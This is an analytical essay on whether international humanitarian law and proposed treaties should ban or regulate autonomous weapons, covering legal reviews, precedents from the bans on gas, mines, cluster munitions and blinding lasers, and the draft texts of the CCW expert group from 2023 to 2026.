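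Tight limits can make even an opaque weapon safe for civilians. Suppose a drone has one warhead, ten minutes of battery and a search area of open sea that surveillance has just shown to contain only enemy warships. Its user may have no idea how the software recognises a warship, but the drone can reach nothing civilian. An attack that endangers no civilians or civilian objects is not indiscriminate, so the ICRC goes too far in treating a weapon as indiscriminate by nature whenever its output is impossible to predict. Under the normal-use standard, however, the army would have to plan to use the drone only within such limits, and the drone's design or the army's orders would have to enforce them.

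### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to decide whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies in peace and war, from the first study of the weapon until its adoption. Because of the words "in some", a reviewer can approve a weapon subject to conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes accurately between combatants and civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed in the rain. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist for its use.

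To set such conditions, the reviewer has to know what the weapon is for, how its developers trained it, how it performed in tests and how closely those tests resembled its expected use. Lawyers seldom have the technical knowledge to judge this alone. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the companies that build the systems own much of the necessary information and may withhold it as a trade secret. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely only on the seller's. If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewer, Buchan suggests restricting the weapon to defence, to stable environments or to direct human control. If such restrictions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

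Software updates complicate weapon reviews, because a review covers only the version examined. The ICRC says a new review is due whenever a modification alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. Buchan would require one after any "material" change, but not after a manufacturer makes a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, including while they are in service.

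Australia's approach suits learned software better. An engineer who retrains a network to find camouflaged tanks may also change how it responds to tractors, and nobody can tell from the amount of new code or data how much the behaviour has changed. The army has to repeat the old tests to find out whether the change is material. If a weapon learns in flight, there is no time to review the change before the strike, so the reviewer would have to approve in advance every way the software's behaviour might change.

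More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Some others may do so secretly. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) described the procedures of nine countries. Among states outside the Protocol, only Israel and the United States are known to review new weapons.

The United States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it to. In its answers to a SIPRI questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) said that an authorised attorney must review every weapon the department intends to acquire, but that there is no single procedure for doing so. The Air Force also requires reviews of weapons it modifies. Buchan and the ICRC argue that states that have not joined Additional Protocol I also have a duty to review weapons,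 because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "ensure respect" for international humanitarian law.

Recent proposals mostly concern how to conduct reviews and tests. In 2023 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed by consensus that reviewers should consider technical performance, intended use, and the possible tasks and types of targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*. The text quoted there sets no acceptable error rate. Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third, held in Geneva in March 2025, where governments described their practices. Goussac, Liivoja and four other specialists have been preparing a guide to good practice, announced in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military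 Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

In September 2025, a global commission of experts recommended that military AI comply with international law at every stage, from design and testing to use. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* contrasts this recommendation with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy for adopting AI faster. Faster adoption does not rule out careful testing, but rare errors take a long time to measure, and frequent updates require measuring them again.

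Better weapons reviews would identify more unpredictable weapons, but they cannot determine how much unpredictability the law allows. Goussac and Liivoja call reviews essential but insufficient, partly because each state applies its own reading of the existing law. Two governments could agree on every test result for the same swarm and still disagree about whether it is lawful.

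## Whether the earlier bans justify a ban on autonomous weapons

States banned gas, landmines and cluster munitions for several reasons, and autonomous weapons fail the tests for indiscriminate weapons only in some designs and settings. The earlier bans therefore do not prove that autonomous weapons should be banned. A ban could still be justified, because states can ban a weapon that passes those tests.

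The ICRC writes that states have used treaties to ban weapons that the general rules did not absolutely prohibit, after weighing each weapon's military usefulness against its humanitarian, legal and ethical risks. The smart mine in an empty desert and the sniper's poisoned dart are examples. So an advocate of a new treaty does not need to show that every autonomous weapon is indiscriminate.

But this also makes the case for a ban harder to make in one respect. A weapon that could not discriminate would be unlawful however useful it was, whereas a comparison of risks and benefits may or may not favor a ban. The earlier treaties show how states weighed other weapons, but they are a guide to autonomous weapons only if these share the features that mattered then.

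### How the weapons compare

| Feature | Poison gas | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons other than mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strike | A soldier's decision to release the gas | The victim's presence or touch | A soldier's decision to fire; for duds, whoever disturbs them | A match between sensor readings and a target profile |
| Harm after the fighting | Usually hours to weeks | Years or decades | Years or decades, from duds | Little once the power runs out, apart from duds |
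| Effect of better technology | Better aim does not answer the objection to poison | Timers shorten the danger | Sensors and self-destruct features can help earn an exemption | Fewer mistaken strikes, but still no human choice of each target |
| Scope of the ban | Toxic chemicals, according to purpose | Explosive devices, according to trigger | Munitions, according to what they release | Would have to cover a way of operating many weapons |
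| Recorded casualties | About 181,000 British soldiers in the First World War | 6,929 in 2025, including other mines and explosive remnants | 1,063 in 2025 | No regular count |
| Military value | Low against troops with protection | Disputed, but higher since the war in Ukraine | High against spread-out forces | High against fast missiles and where jamming blocks operators |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors can verify declared stocks | A mine on the ground is usually proof | A submunition on the ground is usually proof | The hardware may look the same with or without autonomy |

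Autonomous weapons most resemble mines in how they are triggered. A person or object that comes within range of the sensor sets off the strike, and no human checks the target first. They differ most in how long the danger lasts. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions were persuasive in large part because these weapons killed farmers and children years after a war. A drone can't seek targets after its battery runs out, though one that crashes without exploding remains dangerous, like any other dud.

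The lack of recorded casualties from autonomous weapons is harder to interpret, because an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one, and a doctor cannot tell whether a person chose the target. Surgeons can often recognise a mine injury, and the campaign against mines used hospital figures and photographs of people who had lost legs. Autonomous weapons could kill many people before anyone noticed a pattern. But for now their opponents, unlike the opponents of mines, have to argue mainly from forecasts.

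### The case for the analogy

The ICRC's case depends mainly on how the weapons are triggered. Soldiers who lay a mine do not know who will step on it, so states limited where and when mines could be used, and then banned mines that people set off. States have also restricted other weapons in places where soldiers would find it hard to use them lawfully. The CCW's protocols limit booby-traps in populated areas and incendiary weapons where civilians are concentrated. The ICRC regards such rules as "indicative baselines" for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but says the treaty would also have to account for how autonomous weapons work.

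The ICRC also argues that treaties have protected people more strictly than objects. It cites bans on anti-personnel mines, exploding bullets, expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. Similar weapons for use against equipment stayed lawful, including anti-vehicle mines, armour-piercing explosive ammunition, and lasers that damage objects.

This list makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The rules on bullets, fragments and lasers are based on superfluous injury, and since objects cannot suffer, those rules could only have protected people. They are also hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because a bullet from an autonomous gun makes the same wound as one from a soldier's rifle. The remaining precedents are the ban on anti-personnel mines and, on the ICRC's reading of "target object", the exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These two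 are the most relevant, however, because both concern devices that strike whatever they detect.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes a similar proposal based on human rights law. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that operate without "meaningful human control". This means that people control when, where and how armed forces use a weapon, what they use it against, and what effects it has. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under rules that preserve this control, such as limits on area, time and type of target. Neither organisation proposes to ban a ship's missile defences. Even if the analogy with mines holds, it supports a narrower treaty than the one in the last step of the argument from precedent.

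*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* argues that the 1996 mines protocol, which regulated most mines instead of banning them, is a better model for autonomous weapons than the Ottawa treaty, which activists cite in support of a full ban. It argues that regulation would probably do more than a ban to make autonomous weapons comply with international law.

The record on mines does not settle this disagreement, because states signed the Ottawa treaty before the protocol's stricter rules took effect. But armies have neglected to mark and guard their minefields in the past, which is a reason to avoid rules that depend on soldiers taking care during battle. A short battery life would be a more reliable safeguard than an order to fence off an area.

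### The case against the analogy

Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) combines two historical studies to identify twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. Six are that the weapon is ineffective, replaceable, familiar, already subject to some rules, unlikely to disrupt armies or societies, and not yet part of any state's forces. It also helps if the weapon causes superfluous injury, is inherently indiscriminate, and is notorious enough to prompt public activism. The last three factors are that states are committed to the ban, the ban is clear and narrow, and violations are detectable. Crootof finds that only public activism favours a ban on autonomous weapons, and that the other eleven factors are irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable.

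Some of these judgements are too harsh. Crootof writes that autonomous weapons have no history of related regulation, but the 1907 rules on contact mines at sea covered a simple autonomous weapon. The claim that autonomous weapons are novel is also hard to reconcile with Crootof's observation that armed forces already use them.

Crootof's doubts about the scope of a ban are more serious. Designers can add autonomy to a drone, a tank or a ship, so a treaty would have to ban something weapons do rather than a type of object. The Mine Ban Convention shows that lawyers can draft such a rule, since it bans a Claymore set off by a tripwire but allows one set off by an operator. But an inspector can see a tripwire, while a drone can have the same camera, processor and radio link whether or not its software waits for an operator's approval. A software update can also remove the need for approval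 overnight.

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, one of the two studies behind the list, Watts (2015) tries to explain why states accept limits on some weapons but not on others. Watts thinks the most important factor is probably effectiveness, especially whether a weapon can reach enemies that other weapons cannot. Incendiary weapons cause intense suffering, but they can reach soldiers inside bunkers, and they are still lawful against combatants. This is also an exception to the ICRC's pattern of stricter protection for people. Watts thinks chemical weapons were easier to give up because they did little more than terrorise troops or briefly hinder those who were prepared for them.

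States have been especially unwilling to limit new ways of delivering weapons. In 1899 they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When a second conference renewed the declaration in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it, and it did not significantly restrict bombing in later wars. The law eventually regulated what aircraft may attack and how, without banning the aircraft themselves. Autonomy is more like the aeroplane than poison gas in this respect, because it is a way to get an ordinary warhead to a target, sometimes where a remote operator could not.

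Watts also finds that states are somewhat more willing to regulate weapons that cause wounds the usual medical treatment doesn't work on, such as weapons that leave fragments surgeons cannot find with X-rays. Most autonomous weapons fire ordinary bullets or explosives, so doctors can treat the wounds in the usual way.

A later article, *Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016), applies this model to these weapons. It finds some traits that favour regulation, but concludes that states are unlikely to agree soon on a ban or on any specific rule that many would ratify. The main obstacle it identifies is uncertainty about how effective the weapons will be. Crootof already considered them uniquely effective where a human could not survive or react in time. The war in Ukraine has since reduced the uncertainty, at least for software that keeps a drone on course after jamming cuts off its operator. This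 has probably made armies less willing to give up autonomy.

Crootof and Watts mostly predict what governments will accept rather than argue for what governments should do. In Watts's history, nuclear weapons are among the weapons most resistant to regulation, but that resistance does not justify them. Predictions still matter when choosing what kind of treaty to seek, because a ban that the main users reject may protect few people for a long time. Watts observes that mines and cluster munitions were already widespread when states banned them, and advises campaigners in such cases to be patient and persistent. The United States, Russia and China still have not joined either ban. Crootof thinks states might regulate weapons they will not prohibit, and favours a framework treaty on autonomous weapons with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

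Schmitt argues that a ban on autonomous weapons based on speculation about their future form would rule out any uses that might harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do. The exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions gives him some support, because its drafters would hardly have required submunitions to find their own targets if they had thought such targeting wrong in itself.

The exemption is narrow, though. An exempt submunition searches only while it falls, over ground that a gunner has chosen, and one shell can release at most nine. As a precedent, the exemption counts against a total ban and supports allowing autonomous weapons against vehicles and equipment, within tight limits on time, area and number. It does not support allowing a drone that spends hours looking for people, and if the ICRC is right about the meaning of "object", it counts against allowing one.

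### Blinding lasers as a ban before use

Gas, mines and cluster munitions had all injured thousands of people before states adopted the present bans. Campaigners who want states to ban autonomous weapons before they cause similar harm usually cite Protocol IV of the CCW, which states adopted in October 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind. The eye's lens focuses a laser beam on the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can blind a person from far away. In September 1995 the ICRC warned governments that these weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to produce and export them on a large scale. Its public campaign used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

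Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) finds five concerns common to blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: offence to the public conscience, danger to civilians, the risk of proliferation, uncertainty about existing law, and the need to protect legitimate technology. The parallel on proliferation is persuasive. Experts the ICRC consulted in 1991 expected rich countries to have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this prospect helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. The same reasoning could apply to small armed drones, which are cheap and easy to copy.

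The parallel between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is weaker on protecting civilians. Human Rights Watch quotes several governments that spoke of protecting civilians at the 1995 conference, but the conference was also revising the rules on mines, and the organization's own notes show that Mexico's remarks about suffering concerned both mines and lasers. The main legal objection to blinding lasers was that they caused soldiers superfluous injury. Autonomous weapons generally do not, so this objection does not apply to them.

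The ban was also easier to accept because it was narrow. Protocol IV covers only lasers "specifically designed", as at least one of their combat functions, to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. The United States had invested in blinding lasers, but was willing to accept a ban that did not restrict these other uses. Crootof adds that governments knew exactly what they were giving up and had substitutes, including lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Human Rights Watch uses the same example to answer the fear that a ban would hold back useful technology, pointing out that lasers have continued to improve and that surgeons now routinely use them to correct eyesight.

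That reply works for self-driving cars and other civilian robots, which a treaty on weapons would not cover, but it works less well for military software. A laser that measures distance does not do the job of one that blinds, whereas software that finds a target for an operator to approve performs most of the same functions as software that attacks without approval. Moreover, a drone that needs an operator's approval is no substitute for an autonomous one when jamming has cut off the operator.

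Human Rights Watch admits that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, but concludes that this makes a ban more urgent. Crootof replies that the difference affects how willing states are to give the weapons up. Both points are sound, because the more a weapon could change war, the stronger the reasons may be to ban it and to expect powerful states to refuse.

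The ICRC argues that the most successful weapons bans came before armies had used the weapons, and cites the bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. Full compliance is easier when no army has to scrap weapons. But the Hague conference of 1899 also adopted early bans on gas projectiles and on bombing from balloons, and neither prevented the kind of warfare it was meant to stop. Early timing alone therefore explains little about whether a ban succeeds. An early ban on autonomous weapons as a whole is also no longer possible, because armed forces have used some of them for decades. The comparison better fits autonomous weapons that target people, which armies have not yet openly adopted on a large scale.

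The laser ban has the odd result that an army may use a laser to kill a soldier, but not one built to blind a soldier who would otherwise survive. The ICRC defended this by arguing that blinded people are "virtually unable to work or to function independently". Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls that claim fundamentally flawed, and another Just Security essay calls the ICRC's view of disabled people insensitive and its grasp of modern science outdated. The criticism is fair, since many blind people work and live independently.

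Even so, governments accepted the ban, and Crootof calls the distinction "morally bizarre" but explainable. The protocol shows that states will sometimes reject a way of harming soldiers because they find it abhorrent, even when deadlier ways stay lawful. This is the part of the laser precedent that applies best to autonomous weapons, and it applies whether or not they can discriminate.

### A weapon that spares civilians better than soldiers do

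Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that engineers could build an autonomous weapon that harms fewer civilians than human soldiers would in the same attacks, and that armies should use such a weapon if it exists. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It does not shoot out of fear or revenge, and it can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can. Arkin also pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. He supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met the required standard, but opposed a permanent ban.

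Human Rights Watch replies that emotions also restrain soldiers, who may feel compassion and refuse an order to kill civilians. It cites Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, for the claim that most people strongly resist killing, but Grossman relied partly on wartime interviews that historians have since questioned. The evidence on emotion is mixed, since fear and anger have caused massacres and pity has prevented some. This evidence cannot show in advance whether a particular machine would do better than a particular army.

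The comparison between a soldier alone and a machine alone also leaves out the option of combining them. If the software recognises civilians so well, an army can let it propose targets and let a human operator veto them. If the software wrongly selects 2 per cent of civilians and the operator catches half of these errors, the weapon strikes 1 per cent of the civilians it sees. Even if the operator catches none, the rate stays at 2 per cent, because the operator can only cancel strikes.

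However, an operator with a veto may cancel lawful strikes, and waiting for approval may give a missile time to hit a ship or a civilian time to walk into the line of fire. If jamming makes a veto impossible, the army may shell the area instead and kill more people. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest where human approval is impractical and the realistic alternatives are worse, and weaker where an army could keep the operator but prefers not to pay for one.

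Where the argument holds, a ban based only on protecting civilians would be hard to defend. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an attack and the machine would kill four, six more civilians would die under the ban. The duty to take precautions might even require the army to use the machine. An advocate of the ban would have to show that allowing the weapon would cause greater harm elsewhere, for example by making it easier to start wars, or find another reason for the ban.

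### Human dignity as a ground for a ban

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), support a ban for a different reason. They agree that present machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, but they think it unwise to base the case for a ban on this failing, because engineers might one day correct it and campaigners would then lose their main argument. Rosert and Sauer also reject the argument's suggestion that a machine may kill soldiers freely as long as it spares civilians. In their view, a machine that selects a person to kill violates human dignity whoever the victim is, because it treats the person as a data point and does not understand what it means to take a life.

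Rosert and Sauer expect critics to reply that a dead soldier is equally dead whether a person or a machine chose the target. They answer that the difference matters to the victim, who loses the right to be recognised as a human being in death, and even more to the society that does the killing. If no soldier has to bear the burden of having killed, they argue, that society may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. They respond to the objection that dignity is vague by arguing that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague too, and the law of war relies on both.

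The reply about vagueness is good, but two difficulties remain. First, existing weapons kill people whom nobody has recognised as individuals. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference may know nothing about the soldiers there except that they are enemies. If a human decision to fire is enough to respect those soldiers' dignity, a defender of autonomous weapons can point out that a human also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. Rosert and Sauer would have to explain why sorting people by sensor readings is worse than not looking at them at all. They could answer that the crew at least decides to attack those particular soldiers, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon leaves the selection to software. The central question about the dignity argument is whether this difference is important enough to justify a ban.

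The other difficulty is that weapons aimed at vehicles also kill the people inside. The ICRC would ban an autonomous weapon that attacks one soldier on foot but allow one that attacks a tank with a crew of four. This distinction makes sense as a way to reduce mistakes, but less sense as a way to protect dignity, since no person selected the tank's crew either. Someone who relies on dignity alone should either object to both weapons or explain why it matters that the software recognised a tank rather than a person.

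In the thought experiment, a ban based on dignity also demands more of its supporters, who have to accept that an army should use soldiers who will kill ten civilians when a machine would kill four. Human Rights Watch took a similar position in 2018, arguing that autonomous weapons could not respect human dignity even if they could adequately protect human life. The view is coherent, and many people accept absolute limits on torture for similar reasons. But those who hold it should acknowledge that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths, an admission campaigners can avoid by arguing from distinction.

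Human Rights Watch links dignity to existing law through the Martens Clause, which Russia's delegate Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague conference of 1899. Additional Protocol I and many weapons treaties repeat it. Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Lawyers disagree about its effect. Some read it only as a reminder that customary law still applies, others as a guide to interpreting unclear rules, and others as an independent standard that can make a weapon unlawful. Only the last reading would allow public abhorrence to prohibit a weapon directly. On any reading, states may still treat that abhorrence as a reason to write a new treaty, as they did with blinding lasers.

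Opinion polls provide some evidence of such abhorrence. Rosert and Sauer cite surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. These results suggest a campaign based on dignity could win support, but they do not show whether people would still object if the weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

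In 2021 the same two scholars compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and concluded that it followed them too closely. The earlier campaigners had simple messages, that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians, about recognisable weapons with characteristic injuries. Autonomy, by contrast, is an optional function of many weapons and causes no characteristic injury. The name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound like science fiction.

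Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners emphasize dignity over indiscriminateness and ask states to accept a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. Negotiators would then not have to decide exactly which machines belong to the category, but they would still have to say how much control is enough. If the duty is vague, governments may agree to it readily but have trouble complying.

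### Weapons that select people by group

A weapon can also be dangerous because it discriminates too well. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, which Human Rights Watch quotes, warning that autonomous weapons would be "ideal" for tasks such as assassinations and "selectively killing a particular ethnic group". A government could load drones with photographs of its opponents, or with a profile of the clothing or facial features it associates with a minority.

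Such a weapon would pass the aiming test, because its user can direct it at the people the user chooses. The attack would be illegal because the user chose civilians as the target, just as a massacre with rifles would be. More accurate recognition would increase the danger. This concern therefore has almost nothing in common with the second and third steps of the argument from precedent, which are about weapons that strike civilians and soldiers alike.

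Autonomy would matter here because it reduces the number of people needed for a massacre. Massacres usually require many participants, some of whom may refuse, warn the victims or later testify. Human Rights Watch argues that abusive leaders could use autonomous weapons without fearing a mutiny by their troops. The open letter also called the weapons the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", predicting that they would be cheap, need no rare materials and reach the black market.

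Since the law already forbids these killings, a treaty could help mainly by making the weapons harder to obtain. A ban on making and selling autonomous weapons that target people would discourage large manufacturers from offering finished systems, which many armed groups would find easier to buy than to build. It would do less to stop a government with its own engineers, or anyone able to combine a commercial drone with software from the internet. The ban on gas is only a partly encouraging precedent, because inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could watch states destroy their declared stocks but could not do the same for software, which can be copied in seconds.

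*A Hazard to Human Rights* also examines how unintended discrimination could affect people of colour, women and men, and people with disabilities. Software trained on unrepresentative data may recognise some people less reliably than others. For instance, a weapon trained on pictures of people who walk unaided might mistake a crutch for a rifle. More varied training data could reduce such errors, but it could also help someone deliberately single out those groups.

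## What a new treaty would add to existing law

One legal objection to a treaty against autonomous weapons is that it might change nothing, because existing law already forbids any weapon that nobody can use lawfully.

### The redundancy objection

Schmitt raised this objection in 2013 in reply to Human Rights Watch, which had argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the standards of IHL. If they cannot, Schmitt answered, they are "already unlawful as such" under customary law and a ban is redundant. If some autonomous weapons can meet the standards, he argued, a ban would take lawful weapons away from armies.

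The first half of the argument assumes that governments agree on what existing law forbids. The ICRC replies that they disagree about what limits the existing rules place on autonomous weapons. For example, if an army bought the imaginary weapon that is accurate enough for farmland but not for towns, and meant to use it in towns, the American test and the normal-use standard would give different answers, even when applied to the same test results. A treaty could settle the disagreement for the states that joined it.

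Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, qualified its support when the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons finished its work in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, Turkey accepted the word "must" in the group's text only as a reference to obligations that each state already has. It added that joining the consensus did not mean accepting these formulations as settled customary law. Schmitt's argument relies on customary law to bind every state, but Turkey would not confirm that these formulations are part of that law.

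Schmitt also overlooks what a treaty can do besides forbidding use. The customary rule prohibits using indiscriminate weapons. Article 36 requires a state to review a weapon during development, but does not expressly forbid storing or selling a weapon that failed the review. A treaty can forbid both, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did after the 1925 protocol had left states free to keep their gas.

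Specific rules are also easier to apply. An engineer or an export official can check whether a weapon has a target profile for people, but can't easily work out how many civilians it would hit in its normal circumstances of use. The second half of Schmitt's objection is that a simple rule also forbids some otherwise lawful attacks, such as one on soldiers in an empty desert. It does, and states knowingly accepted that drawback when they banned smart mines. Supporters of a new ban still have to show that the lawful uses it would forbid are worth giving up.

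The ICRC concedes that a rigorous legal review should already lead a state to adopt many of the limits the ICRC wants in a treaty. Much of the treaty would therefore be redundant for a government that conducts such reviews and reads the law as the ICRC does. But few countries are known to review new weapons, and some of those read the law differently from the ICRC.

Governments' resistance to a treaty is weak evidence that it would add to their obligations, since they would lose little by signing a text that only repeated them. But they may also refuse to sign a restatement because courts and critics could read more into it than they intended. Turkey's long list of reservations suggests that it had this worry.

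### What three drafts would prohibit

Most proposals take a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. A ship's missile defences, for example, could stay in service under rules about where and how the crew may switch them on. The approach has wide support partly because it leaves open which weapons to ban.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The United States and six allies (Australia, Canada, Britain, Japan, Poland and South Korea) proposed a narrower ban in draft articles they submitted to the CCW in 2023. The expert group's provisional *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, falls between the two.

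| Subject | ICRC proposal | United States and allies, 2023 | CCW expert group, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently indiscriminate weapons | Addressed through the ban on unpredictable weapons | Bans on designs intended for unlawful attacks | Ban on use |
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | No separate ban | Ban on use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No ban | No explicit ban, but states "should" restrict use to "military objects" |
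| Other autonomous weapons | Binding limits on targets, time, area, number of strikes and the presence of civilians | Safeguards such as legal reviews, testing and training | Similar limits on targets, time, area and number, mostly as recommendations |
| Making, keeping and selling | Rules cover development as well as use | Rules cover design | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL |

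The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". Schmitt's objection is correct about this clause, which forbids the use of weapons that could not be used lawfully anyway. The clause does not specify whether a weapon must be unlawful in every conceivable use or only in its normal one, so each government could continue to apply its own test. Adding the words "in its normal or expected circumstances" would extend the law for states that now follow the American test, and might rule out the weapon bought for towns.

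A second clause in the December draft bans the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I mentions only limiting effects. Adding "anticipated" makes explicit that users must be able to foresee the effects, a useful clarification for software that behaves unexpectedly. But "as required by IHL" refers back to existing law, so the clause sets no limit of its own on how uncertain the effects can be.

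The American and allied draft also mostly restated the law, and its title described the measures as based on IHL. It would have prohibited autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, to conduct attacks in which the civilian harm would always be excessive, or to conduct attacks outside the responsibility of a human command. These bans would apply before anyone fired the weapon, which makes them somewhat more useful than a rule on use. But they depend on what the designer intended, so a manufacturer would not break them by building a weapon that is meant to attack soldiers but often mistakes farmers for soldiers.

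The ICRC's proposals go well beyond existing law, although the ICRC presents them as grounded in it. The ban on unpredictable weapons would require users to be able to explain how a weapon works, which the effects test does not require. The ban on targeting people would cover even a weapon that attacks soldiers where no civilians are present. Neither addition is a defect if states want new protection, but Schmitt could fairly say that both would forbid some attacks that are now lawful.

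The ICRC's proposed limits on the remaining weapons are also stricter than existing law. One would confine them to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The proportionality rule sometimes allows an officer to attack an enemy radar next to a farmhouse, but this limit would prevent the officer from using an autonomous munition to do it. Read literally, it would also stop an army from using an automatic gun to shoot down rockets over a base in a city, even though the gun may protect nearby civilians. The ICRC asks for "a combination" of limits, so negotiators could make an exception for such defences.

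The December draft lists several similar limits, but only as measures that states "should" adopt. One is that a weapon should not be able to change its own mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would address weapons that learn during a mission, which are the hardest to test. If negotiators replaced "should" with "must", these limits would add more to existing law than the draft's prohibitions do.

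### What the expert group removed

The clause on making, acquiring and transferring weapons was the draft's clearest addition to the general rules, even though it applied only to weapons that could not comply with IHL. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, deleted it at the group's last session. According to an automatic UN transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had, so he left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to address the risk of weapons being passed on to unauthorised users.

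Switzerland called what remained a minimum basis for further work and warned that more deletions could endanger the whole package. More deletions followed the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. A longer summary from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), adds that the deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and users to consider ethics. The *Post* relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. It described a closed session in which the two countries had about ten lawyers each and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

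The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones, according to the same report. The United States may therefore have objected less to the safeguards themselves than to accepting them internationally, although the directive is also under revision.

The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. At a meeting the following week, the chair said the text still contained a description of autonomous weapons, prohibitions and other rules based on IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility (*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, UN transcript). Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

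One useful part that survived was the description, which depends on what a system "is capable of". The group rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by calling autonomous attack a secondary feature. Drafters closed a similar loophole in the Mine Ban Convention when they dropped the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

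Supporters of a treaty still thought they could build on the text. In August, before the deletions, the ICRC (2026) had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027, but asked for a ban on targeting people and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also described the adopted version as a sufficient foundation, though one that did not fully reflect the progress states had made.

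### Why governments disagree

The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty because it considers existing IHL adequate. In the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) quotes a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. Two diplomats said that the United States had formally asked at least six countries for their backing.

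Russia also makes the redundancy objection. At the September meeting it also said that it saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had major advantages that could reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. This would preserve the differences between governments that a treaty is supposed to remove. Two states could both promise human control while one required an operator to approve every strike and the other required only that somebody launch the weapon.

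China's position is harder to classify. In September it supported the continuing development of rules on new technologies within the CCW, and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It has said since 2018 that it favours banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones narrowly. In a 2022 paper it listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, no human controls them at any point in their task, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they teach themselves abilities beyond what humans expect. If the ban covers only weapons with all five, it would prohibit weapons that hardly any army would want to build. The fourth characteristic also makes the ban largely redundant, because a weapon that can only kill indiscriminately is already unlawful.

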